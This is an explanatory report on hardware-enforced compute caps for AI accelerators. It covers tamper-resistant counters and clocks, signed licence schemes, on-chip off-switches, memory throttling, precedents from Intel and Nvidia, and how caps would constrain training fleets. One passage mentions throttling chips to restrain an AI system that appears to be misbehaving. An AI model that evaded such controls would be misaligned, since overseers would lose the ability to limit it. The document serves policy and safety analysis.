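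An error that raises the count is just as awkward. If a fault flipped the top bit of an 80-bit total from 0 to 1, the chip would appear to have done 19 years of extra work. Nobody could correct the mistake, because nobody can lower the counter, so the chip would need to store the total with error-correcting codes and check it carefully before making any change permanent.

Keeping the long-term record elsewhere avoids most of these problems. In Matetic and colleagues' system, several machines store one another's counters. An update takes only a few milliseconds and causes no wear, and undoing the record requires returning every participating machine to its initial state. This works well when the machines have different owners or an attacker can reach only some of them, but it is much less convincing in a data centre where one company owns every chip.

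Petrie suggests that a regulator could hold the record instead for chips without secure storage. Each time the chip started, it would generate a random number, which the regulator would have to include in a signed permission. Old permissions wouldn't match the new number, so the chip wouldn't need to remember them. But every restart would require a reply from the regulator, and the chip could no longer enforce a cap by itself.

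### Keeping track of the date

A monthly cap, unlike a lifetime cap, needs a trustworthy clock that keeps running while the chip is switched off, so that the allowance renews on time. The clock doesn't have to be very accurate. If it ran 1% fast, the owner would get about 12.1 monthly allowances a year instead of 12. O'Gara and colleagues propose a real-time clock that continuously corrects for temperature and pressure, with a battery inside a protective enclosure to keep it running during shipping and storage. If the sensors detected something abnormal, the chip could delete the keys it needs to use licences.

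When the battery dies, the clock stops, and the safest response depends on the kind of limit. With a monthly cap, the next allowance arrives late, which disadvantages the owner but doesn't weaken the limit. A licence with a fixed expiry date, however, would never expire. A chip that used both would need to withhold new allowances and suspend dated licences until it received a reliable date.

Intel once offered something close to this in its SGX platform services, which included trusted time for enforcing time limits on computers that couldn't reach a time server. But Intel says the SGX development kit for Linux, the operating system most data centres use, has no functions for trusted time or monotonic counters. Some cloud companies get the time from a central source and use a TPM for counting.

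An accelerator could likewise accept signed dates from outside. If it accepted only dates later than the last one it had seen, replaying an old message would have no effect, and delaying a new one would only postpone the owner's next allowance. The messages would need to travel in only one direction, so they could share the link that *Technical Options* suggests for delivering licences, which runs through a data diode, a device that physically prevents data from flowing back out. This design needs no battery, but somebody would have to keep issuing dates for as long as the chip is in use.

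Monthly licences based on clock cycles wouldn't need a real-time clock on the chip, because the regulator would decide when to issue the next one. However, an owner could leave chips idle and save up licences. Petrie would have the regulator ask for proof that a chip had used its earlier licences before issuing more.

### Three places for the counter

Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering that differ in cost, in what they protect, and in how easily they could hold a total for years.

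The cheapest design adapts the performance counters that accelerators already have. It would need extra logic to compare the count with a limit, and somewhere to save the total. The H100 must already have some secure permanent memory, because it can block outdated versions of its built-in software, but Petrie couldn't establish how much of that memory was free. Ansari considers adapting existing counters the weakest design against a determined owner, because the built-in software can access them.

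In a second design, one auxiliary processor inside a sealed enclosure controls the meter. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. It is well suited to keeping a long-term total because the enclosure could also hold the flash memory, the capacitor, the clock and the battery. Designers could base the processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source security designs that outsiders can inspect. But the whole design depends on this one processor. If it handles all of the chip's traffic, it could also slow the chip down, and Ansari found no published estimate of the slowdown.

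The third design, from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the job across thousands of small blocks. Each block would check licences and keep its own allowance, so disabling one would achieve very little. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few, because smartcards and payment terminals need considerable extra circuitry to resist eavesdropping and deliberate electrical faults. But even if each block needed ten times as many, the total would be only 5% of the chip's transistors.

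Storage is harder for the distributed blocks. Giving each of 10,000 blocks its own permanent memory would be expensive, and a shared memory would bring back the single weak point. The design instead gives each block a random number generator of about 70 transistors, which lets it recognise a new licence without a record of old ones. This works well for renewable licences but is poorly suited to a lifetime cap, which needs a total that survives every restart.

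### Comparing several meters

Measuring the chip's work in more than one way would make any of these designs more reliable. *Technical Options* lists memory contents, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and electricity use as possible sources. Someone falsifying the total would then have to falsify all the measurements consistently.

This helps only if the measurements are independent. Comparing two identical operation counters would reveal a random fault in one of them, but not a mistake in how both define an operation. An operation count and a count of busy cycles make a better pair, because they come from different signals.

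The guarantee processor can have backups too. *Technical Options* suggests using three processors from different manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and acting on the answer that at least two of them agree on. Aircraft and car designers use similar arrangements to tolerate faults. However, more suppliers mean more opportunities for sabotage, since one compromised processor might be able to interfere with the chip.

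False alarms limit how strict the comparison can be. If each chip's meters disagreed by accident once a century, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. At that rate, Petrie's penalty of losing the rest of the current licence would be tolerable if licences were small and easy to replace, but permanently disabling the chip would be much harder to justify.

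### Which adversaries could each design withstand?

CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, which differ mostly in how hard owners would try to get around the mechanism and whether they would mind being caught.

Adapted performance counters would probably be good enough in a minimally adversarial setting, such as a reputable cloud company under domestic regulation, provided they had signed firmware (the chip's built-in software) and a total that administrators couldn't reset. The owner would have legal obligations and employees who might report cheating, so the counter would mainly have to prevent mistakes and casual manipulation.

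A covert adversary will cheat if it expects not to be caught. *Technical Options* gives the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests. Against such an owner, the sealed processor looks like the best choice, provided that opening the enclosure leaves permanent evidence and inspectors come to look for it. Data centres usually have cameras already, and tamper-evident seals are familiar from nuclear inspections.

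Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If an owner had tampered with 1% of a large cluster, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Tampering with 1% of the chips would also add little computing power, so an owner who wanted a real advantage would have to tamper with many more, at a greater risk of detection. This assumes that inspectors can recognise tampering, and *Technical Options* reports that some Cold War seal designs could apparently be defeated.

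The enclosure can also protect the count directly. A physical unclonable function derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in a material, such as variations in the electrical properties of a mesh built into the enclosure wall. If the chip encrypted its saved total with that key, damaging the wall would make the total unreadable. This protection needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, so *Technical Options* recommends adding sensors that respond to tampering within about a millisecond.

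An openly adversarial owner, such as a government that has abandoned a treaty, doesn't care about leaving evidence, so the enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could reach the counter. IBM and Private Machines sell small security devices with the highest US government rating for physical protection, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200, and the cooling air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's wall. *Technical Options* says that nation states could probably defeat even the best enclosures available today.

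The distributed blocks are aimed at this kind of owner. Ansari argues that even a government with specialised laboratories would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips individually, and this design would require many separate changes to each chip. That makes it the most promising of the three against open defiance, but nobody has built it. Because the blocks are copies of one another, a mistake in their shared logic could also make them all fail at once.

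None of these designs helps if someone altered the chip before it left the factory. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to check that a manufacturer had made a chip as designed. They found that no single technique was sufficient and recommended combining several. For countries that don't trust each other's chips, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on guarded buildings and monitoring equipment that operators could add to existing hardware. It treats seals and secret keys as only one layer of protection. This approach may be more realistic between rival governments, but it requires someone to watch the chip, and avoiding that is the main attraction of a self-enforcing cap.

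## What happens when the count reaches the limit?

The chip can stop or run more slowly. O'Gara and colleagues allow for either when a licence runs out. Most published designs stop the chip. The most detailed is Petrie's 2024 firmware-based scheme for offline licensing.

### Petrie's licence, step by step

A licence in this scheme is a small file containing one chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (10¹⁵ in Petrie's example). The regulator signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret. The chip holds the matching public key, which lets it check signatures but not create them.

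1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the version isn't older than a minimum recorded on the chip. Otherwise the owner could load firmware that ignores licences.
2. The chip looks in its memory for a licence. The chip ID must match its own, the licence number must be higher than any it has used before, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for example), and the signature must be the regulator's.
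3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message asking for one and does no computation.
4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records its number and then adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. The chip works normally while the allowance falls with each clock cycle.
6. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

In step 4, the chip records the licence number before it adds the cycles. If the power fails between the two, the owner loses a licence. If the order were reversed, a power failure could let the chip accept the same licence twice. The owner also has to use licences in numerical order, because a chip that has used licence 43 will never accept 42.

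The chip loses any unused allowance when the power goes off, so a shutdown at a random moment wastes half a licence on average, or about three days of running time for an H100. This is only an inconvenience if the regulator replaces licences freely, but if licences ration computation, the owner loses that computation too. Petrie proposes solving this with rewritable memory that the owner can't alter.

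Petrie also notes that anyone who stole the regulator's private key could sign unlimited licences. To guard against this, the scheme could require signatures from more than one regulator, such as any two out of three. The manufacturer's key needs equal protection, because the firmware it signs contains the whole licensing mechanism.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes much the same scheme with the allowance measured in FLOP, so that national or international authorities could pause large training runs by refusing to renew it. Only step 5 would change, because it would need an operation counter instead of a clock.

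In 2024, Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six. Two years later, Ansari still found no working prototype of on-chip metering. The scheme also doesn't specify how the firmware would halt the chip, so it is unclear how hard the halt would be to disable.

### Thousands of small off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) focuses on how to halt the chip. It describes thousands of security blocks, each with its own allowance of operations. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation the block authorises. When the allowance is zero, the block stops doing a small job that the rest of the chip depends on.

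A block's job could be very simple. For example, it might contain a switch that sends data left if the first bit of the data's address is 0 and right if it is 1. If the switch stops, data no longer reaches the right place and the computation fails. No central circuit has to send the chip a stop signal, so there is no single signal for an owner to suppress.

The chip is off unless somebody renews its permission. Petrie chose this design because a regulator can't reliably send a stop command to a smuggled chip that is offline in an unknown location.

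Most of the estimated 40,000 transistors per block are in the circuit that checks signatures. A published version of that circuit needs just under 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie bases the estimate on other people's circuits and reports no prototype or simulation. Petrie acknowledges that fitting thousands of blocks into a chip could complicate its layout, and that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work.

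Renewal is more demanding than in the 2024 scheme. Each block generates a 128-bit random number, and the authoriser has to sign a licence for that particular number. The chance that a block will repeat a number from an old licence is negligible. But every restart sets all the allowances to zero, and licences can't be stored in advance because each one needs a new number. After a power cut, a whole data centre would have to wait for the authoriser to sign new licences.

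The random numbers also have to be sent out of the data centre. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of data per renewal and notes that this could worry operators of data centres with no outside connection. At 16 bytes per number, 10 kilobytes covers about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. That is still a tiny file, but because it has to be sent out, the chip couldn't receive its licences over a strictly one-way link.

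A related circuit is further along in development. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis (Forzani, 2026), describes a switch that disables or slows a chip when a trusted outside monitor sends an authenticated command. Forzani wrote the circuit in a hardware description language, added it to two GPU designs and verified that it accepted genuine commands and rejected repeated ones. Checking a command took about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a microsecond at an H100's speed, and the cryptographic circuit occupied less than a millionth of the chip's area. This is good evidence that a chip can check a signed message quickly and with little added circuitry. But the switch doesn't count anything, and it leaves the chip running until a command arrives, which is the approach Petrie rejected for smuggled chips.

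### Slowing the chip by degrees

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) proposes slowing a chip instead of stopping it. The method restricts the supply of data and leaves the matrix units alone. It involves two parts of the chip's memory: the L2 cache, which all of the processor blocks share, and the smaller "shared memory" inside each block.

They tested about ten possible restrictions and chose four. The table shows how much each reduced speed at its most severe setting. An 80% reduction means the same work takes five times as long.

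| Restriction | Most severe setting | Speed lost reading a prompt | Speed lost generating text |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | One-eighth of the cache usable | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay | Eight times the normal delay | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache response rate | One-eighth of the normal rate | 66% | 19% |
| Shared memory access | 4 of 32 memory banks at a time | 63% | 17% |

The two kinds of work respond so differently because a chip reading a long prompt uses each piece of data many times, while a chip generating text spends most of its time waiting for new data. Shrinking the cache slows prompt reading, and delaying each request for data slows text generation. A cap meant to slow every AI workload would therefore have to apply at least two restrictions together. For most pairs of restrictions, the combined slowdown was smaller than the product of the two individual slowdowns, because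 one bottleneck hid the other.

The restrictions would need little extra hardware. On a chip like the A100, three of them need between about 5,000 and 11,000 one-bit storage cells each, and the fourth needs none. They would also act quickly. Restricting shared memory took full effect within about 5,000 clock cycles. Shrinking the cache took about 80,000 cycles, because data already in the closed part stays there until the chip replaces it. The paper gives those 80,000 cycles as about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed of 1.41 GHz they take 57 microseconds.

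All of the slowdowns were measured on a simulated A100. Ma and Forzani tested only inference, running matrix multiplication and attention calculations with the dimensions of three language models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B). They didn't test training, which probably behaves more like processing a prompt, since both consist of large matrix products.

The tests also covered six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics code. The memory restrictions slowed these much less than the AI workloads, except for one program that relied heavily on shared memory. An owner whose chip had its memory restricted after reaching an AI limit might therefore still be able to use it for other work. Switching off some of the processor blocks slowed nearly everything.

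Ma and Forzani instead want to restrain an AI system that appears to be misbehaving, so a threat detector would trigger their restrictions. A counter could trigger them too, but the result wouldn't be a strict cap. An H100 that slowed to a fifth of its peak rate after reaching a limit of 10²¹ operations would do another 10²¹ in the next 59 days. Slowing the chip may make it unattractive to smugglers, but it can't guarantee that a training run stays below a threshold.

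### Renewing licences for 100,000 chips

Petrie's example licence lasts an H100 about 6.3 days, so a company with 100,000 chips would need nearly 16,000 renewals a day, or about 11 a minute. Petrie suggests that, in the simplest case, an owner could email the regulator a list of chip IDs. The regulator could approve the whole list at once, but software would have to sign and deliver the licences.

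The off-switch design multiplies this work, because each block needs its own licence. Petrie assumes two licences per block per day. With 10,000 blocks on each of 100,000 chips, the authoriser would have to produce two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second.

Larger licences would need fewer renewals but weaken the regulator's control. A 30-day licence would cut renewals for 100,000 chips to about 3,300 a day. But if the regulator stopped issuing licences in an emergency, some chips could keep running for a month, compared with 6.3 days under the example licence. Spare licences stored on the chips would lengthen the delay further. O'Gara and colleagues list the size of a licence and how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips among the open research questions.

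The chips in a large training run would need spare licences. If 16,000 chips each had only one licence, and the licences ran out at random times, a chip would halt every 34 seconds on average. Starting all the licences at the same moment wouldn't solve this, because chips don't run at exactly the same speed. Two chips whose average clock speeds differed by 1% would use up their licences about an hour and a half apart.

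### One halted chip in a training run

The chips training a large model usually work in lockstep. Each chip calculates how the weights should change, based on its share of the data or its part of the model. The chips then combine their results, update the weights and begin the next step together. If one chip doesn't deliver its result, the others can't finish the step.

If one chip in a 10,000-chip training run halts for an hour and the others wait for it, the run loses about 10,000 chip-hours. In practice, the software would stop waiting after a while and restart from the last saved copy of the model, using a spare chip. If it saved a copy every hour, the run would lose half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours, plus the time needed to restart.

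A slowed chip can be nearly as disruptive as a halted one. The other chips have to wait for it at every step, so if one drops to a fifth of its normal speed, the whole job does too. Engineers may also take longer to find the cause, since nothing has stopped.

This makes false alarms disruptive. Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,000 H100s averaged 8.6 interruptions a day without a compute cap. If a cap halted each chip by mistake once a century, a run of that size would have 0.44 extra interruptions a day, about 5% more, which an operator could tolerate. At one mistake per chip per year, there would be 44 extra interruptions a day, or one every 33 minutes. If each restart took 15 minutes, the job would be down for 11 hours of every 24, not counting the time spent repeating lost work.

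The off-switch design would require very reliable blocks. If one faulty block can spoil a chip's results, each block in a 10,000-block chip must fail no more than once in a million years to keep the chip from halting by mistake more than once a century. Tolerating a few failed blocks would relax this requirement but make the off-switch easier to overcome.

When a chip uses up its allowance, a short warning before it stops would avoid most of the damage by giving the owner time to save the model and replace the chip. An extra hour of running would use 6.6 × 10¹² cycles, only 0.7% of Petrie's example licence, and the regulator could subtract those cycles from the next licence.

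### Intel's licences and Nvidia's mining limit

Intel On Demand, a licensing system that resembles parts of these proposals, let owners of some Xeon server processors pay to switch on circuits already in the chip, such as accelerators for moving and analysing data. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the owner wrote a key certificate into the processor's permanent memory, then the licence. The processor checked the licence against the certificate and changed its own settings, but the new feature became fully active only after a complete restart. Restarting was fine for a one-off purchase but would be a serious nuisance for a compute licence that ran out every six days.

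On Demand also had a meter. According to Intel (2022), one counter recorded the processor's total powered-up time and could only rise, while others recorded the time for individual features. The normal unit was one second, so a 32-bit counter would last 136 years. Outsiders could request signed evidence from the processor that the meter record was genuine. Intel's commercial product therefore combined signed licences, chip IDs and a verifiable meter, but the meter counted time instead of arithmetic, and the licences controlled optional features instead of the whole chip.

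Customers disliked paying again for circuits they had already bought. In *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, Tom's Hardware doubts that Intel's pay-as-you-go licensing scheme ever became popular. Intel archived the scheme's public software repository on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot, and appears to have abandoned the scheme. Buyers might object even more to a compute cap, which could disable everything they had paid for.

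Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is a closer precedent for slowing a chip against its owner's wishes. In 2021, miners were buying graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the software for the new RTX 3060 card would detect when it was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Games would still run at full speed, and Nvidia launched a separate range of processors for miners.

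In May 2021, Nvidia extended the limit to three more models, but only to newly made cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* made clear that cards customers already owned kept their full speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* reported that the new cards also wouldn't work with driver software from before the limit. Petrie's minimum firmware version has the same purpose.

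Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with RTX 30-series cards lasted less than two years, and miners had largely overcome it before it ended. In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need graphics cards, which removed the reason for the limit. About a month later, Nvidia released a driver without it. PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a cryptocurrency similar to Ethereum for *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), and the new driver raised the card's mining speed from 75 million to 103 million calculations a second.

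Nvidia's software had to recognise a particular kind of work, but a cap on all computation only has to measure use, so Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler to build. Updating chips already in use would be harder, and Nvidia didn't attempt it. Petrie hopes governments could require the update or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty.

Nvidia removed its hashrate limit through an ordinary driver update and didn't mention the change in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (October 13, 2022). A manufacturer could remove a firmware-based compute cap in the same way, so a regulator would have to inspect every new version before the manufacturer signed it.

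## What would a lifetime or per-period cap constrain?

Even a cap that no firmware update could remove would limit only the chip that contains it. If each of N chips may do at most C operations, the fleet can do at most N × C in total, which its owner could divide among a thousand small jobs or use entirely on one training run.

To rule out a run of R operations on N chips, a regulator would have to set each chip's cap, C, below R / N. The right cap therefore depends on how many chips an owner can bring together, which can change long after the chips leave the factory.

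### A lifetime cap and a run of 10²⁶ operations

The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara and colleagues. With exactly 100,000, each chip's share of a 10²⁶ run would be 10²¹ operations. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so its share would take

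10²¹ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

At the same utilisation, the chip could do 6.2 × 10²² operations in five years, and its share of the run is 1.6% of that.

A lifetime cap just under 10²¹ operations per chip would prevent 100,000 chips from completing a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations, but it would also make each chip unusable after a month of ordinary work. A cap high enough to allow five years of ordinary work would let the same chips do 6.2 × 10²⁷ operations in total, enough for 62 forbidden runs.

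Choosing a value in between doesn't help, because a cap that only just blocks a run lets each chip work for as long as the run would have taken, whatever the chip's speed or utilisation. A chip working at s operations per second reaches a cap of C operations after C / s seconds, and a fleet of N such chips completes a run of R operations in R / (N × s) seconds. These times are equal when C = R / N, the threshold for blocking the run.

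Larger fleets make the problem worse. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025. It converts each fleet into the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed. The last two columns below are calculated as if each of these were an H100 running in BF16 at 40% utilisation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Lifetime cap per chip needed to block a 10²⁶ run | Working time before each chip stops |
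|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 days |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.8 days |

A developer is unlikely to put its whole fleet on one run, since the chips are spread across many data centres and needed for other work. But a cap that works without outside checks has to be set with that possibility in mind.

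A very low lifetime cap would still make large runs more expensive. One-year rentals of H100s fell to a little over $2 an hour in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that price, 29 days on one chip cost about $1,500, and a 10²⁶-operation run cost about $150 million. Suppose a $25,000 chip stopped permanently after 10²¹ operations. A developer would have to buy 100,000 chips for $2.5 billion, and all of them would be useless after the run. That is nearly 17 times the rental cost, but only 5% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. The richest developers could probably still afford the run, but hardly anyone else would buy the chips.

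### A monthly allowance works like a slower chip

Suppose a cap limited each H100 to 10²⁰ operations a month. That averages 3.8 × 10¹³ per second, about 4% of the H100's dense peak and an eighth of the A100's. At 40% utilisation, the chip would use up its allowance in just under three days. An owner would need about ten capped chips to do the work of one uncapped chip.

Over a long job, a monthly cap has much the same effect as a slower chip. A fleet of 100,000 capped chips could do 10²⁵ operations a month, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would need ten monthly allowances. Without the cap, it would take 29 days. The developer could save the model whenever the chips stopped and resume the following month. The delay might be serious for a company racing its competitors, but the cap wouldn't prevent the run.

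Unlike a slow chip, a capped chip can work at full speed until its allowance is gone. If a 10²⁶-operation run were split across a fleet the size of OpenAI's, each chip would perform 5.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, a little over half of its monthly allowance. The fleet could finish the run within the cap in 40 hours. If the same chips were permanently held to 4% of their peak speed, the run would take about two and a half weeks.

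Shorter periods would reduce these bursts. A daily allowance of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations gives the same monthly total, but the chip would stop after about 2.3 hours of work each day. Large training runs would then progress at roughly the average speed the regulator intended. But daily stops would be very disruptive for a company serving customers, unless it slowed its chips evenly or rotated the work between them.

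### Who would run out of operations?

Much of the computation that a cap would restrict is unrelated to training frontier models. McKinsey estimates that inference took up 47% of AI computing in 2025 and will take up about 60% by 2030, according to *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里* (冀, 2026), a Chinese article on the computing needs of inference.

The figures for individual developers are similar. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training that year and about $2.7 billion on inference, a 60:40 split. The inference figure is less certain because Epoch AI derived it from Anthropic's reported revenue and profit margin.

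Research and development also includes much more than final training runs. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other research. If the same was true in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of the company's computing, so more than three-quarters of a uniform cut would have fallen on other work.

A cap on only the chips used for training would require someone to check what each chip was doing, because developers can move chips between training and inference. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules its training around the hours of peak customer use to save money, which suggests that at least some of its training and inference share the same capacity.

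How much a cap restricts inference depends on how fully the operator uses the chip's arithmetic capacity. For example, when an H100 generates text with a 70-billion-weight model, each token takes about 21 milliseconds of reading weights from memory and only 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic. Each token requires about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, so a chip serving one user around the clock would perform about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ in a month. That is less than a fifth of the 10²⁰ allowance, so the cap wouldn't affect the owner.

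But operators normally serve many users at once, so each reading of the weights serves them all. With six users, the chip would slightly exceed the monthly allowance. With 32, it would reach the limit in five or six days. The cap allows about 700 million tokens a month from this model, however the operator groups the requests, so it would limit a busy, efficiently run server but not a mostly idle one.

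The busiest servers could use up their allowances as fast as chips in training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. While the rack generates answers for one group of users, its matrix units are partly idle, and operators can use them to process another group's prompts. Arithmetic becomes the overall limit at around 870 simultaneous users for prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, and at around 130 users for prompts of 25,000 tokens. After fitting its model of the rack to 111 test runs, Epoch estimated that chips achieve about 65% of their peak in stages limited by arithmetic, well above the 40% assumed here for training.

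The growing use of AI agents would make a monthly cap more restrictive. According to Anthropic's figures, which 冀 cites, an agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a group of agents uses about 15 times as many.

Most chips also belong to people who aren't training frontier models. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably operating at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million of them, or 38%. Other users' work ranges from recommending advertisements to academic research. A university with eight H100s could do only about 5 × 10²³ operations in five years, half a percent of a 10²⁶ run. Under a universal lifetime cap of 10²¹ operations per chip, it would still lose its chips after 29 days of use.

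A regulator could give small owners a larger allowance, because an owner with fewer than about 1,600 H100s couldn't do 10²⁶ operations in five years at 40% utilisation, even without a cap. However, the regulator would need to know whether several small owners were working together or renting their chips to the same customer.

A more generous lifetime cap would mainly affect a chip's later users. Accelerators stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches, according to an Epoch estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. An H100 bought just before its successor's launch and run at 40% utilisation for 3.9 years would do 4.9 × 10²² operations. A cap at that level would barely affect a frontier developer who bought the chip then, because the developer would be replacing it by the time it stopped. It would constrain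 whoever used the chip next, probably for inference, where older and mid-range chips are still useful.

### What happens as fleets grow and methods improve?

A fixed cap per chip allows more total operations with each chip added. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. To limit the 2023 fleet to 10²⁶ operations, a regulator would have set a lifetime cap of 9.7 × 10²⁰ operations per H100-equivalent. The same cap would have allowed the fleet at the end of 2025 to perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations.

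The regulator could keep lowering the cap to compensate, but the cap would soon be tiny. The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. To hold the world's total allowance constant for two years, the regulator would have to cut the allowance per H100-equivalent by a factor of nearly 12. A chip that could have worked for 29 days could then work for only two and a half. Chips already sold with a fixed lifetime cap would keep their old allowances, so the whole reduction would fall on new ones.

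Setting the same cap for every type of chip would also distort what people buy. Epoch AI counts one GB200 as about 2.5 H100s. If both were capped at 10²¹ operations over their lifetimes, the GB200 would reach the cap sooner but perform no more operations in total, so a buyer planning a large run would have a reason to buy more of the slower, cheaper chips.

Better methods also weaken the cap, because developers can do more with each operation. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of this gain may have come from busier matrix units or faster memory, which don't reduce the number of operations a task requires. A fixed allowance of operations would therefore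 probably have covered somewhat less than 1.8 times as much work.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends tamper-proof caps as part of a worldwide pause on the largest training runs. It acknowledges that any fixed threshold will become outdated, and suggests that a panel of experts revise it regularly with the help of capability tests. The panel would lower the threshold when a new model matched an older one's results with less computation. The paper doesn't specify which tests to use, and it calls for a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. A regulator could apply the revisions through renewable licences.

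### What a cap on each chip can do

A cap is much better suited to rationing a known fleet. If two governments agreed on how many operations each could do in a year, and each knew how many chips the other had, the number of chips times the cap on each chip (N × C) would give an upper limit on the total. They wouldn't have to distinguish training from inference or inspect any model, though they would have to agree on what counts as an operation.

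Concentrated ownership makes such a scheme more practical. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. OpenAI gets most of its capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a limit on any one owner's fleet wouldn't limit OpenAI's total.

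Outsiders don't know N very accurately either. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that Google DeepMind's fleet is between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The limit on total operations would be uncertain by the same factor of 2.5 unless Google disclosed more or the chips were on a register.

The ration might also have to be severe to achieve much. If 16 million H100-equivalents were operating, an allowance of 10²⁰ operations per chip per month would limit the world's chips to about a tenth of what they could do at 40% utilisation. That would still permit 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations a month, enough for sixteen runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

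Caps are most convincing against stolen and smuggled chips. Suppose smugglers divert 10,000 H100s. If each chip had a lifetime cap that allowed five years of ordinary work, the chips could together do up to 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cap would hardly matter. If each chip instead held one of Petrie's example licences, they could together do at most 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations in BF16 before stopping, about half the EU's threshold. N × C is a useful limit here because N is fairly small and nobody will renew the licences, and it applies even if the regulator never finds the chips.

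This could make export controls less sweeping. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a government that worries about chips reaching China through a third country. If it could find and deactivate diverted chips, companies might be able to keep selling to that third country. Expiring allowances would work in much the same way if the regulator refused to renew the licences of chips whose owners couldn't account for them. O'Gara and colleagues caution that governments would need extremely high confidence in such mechanisms before relaxing existing controls.

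Finally, an allowance that runs out gives the regulator a regular opportunity to question the chips' owner. *Technical Options* suggests making each new licence conditional on evidence that the chips had been used according to the rules. For example, the owner might have to show records of recent training runs, including how large they were. The cap would give the owner a strong reason to produce those records.

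A 10²⁶-operation run on 100,000 H100s takes 29 days, so chips with Petrie's example licence would need about four renewals during the run, and the regulator could stop it partway through by refusing one. With a fleet the size of OpenAI's, the same run would take 40 hours and could start and finish between two renewals. Shorter licences would prevent this but would add to the thousands of renewals a day that a large fleet would already need.

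### Passing the count from chip to chip

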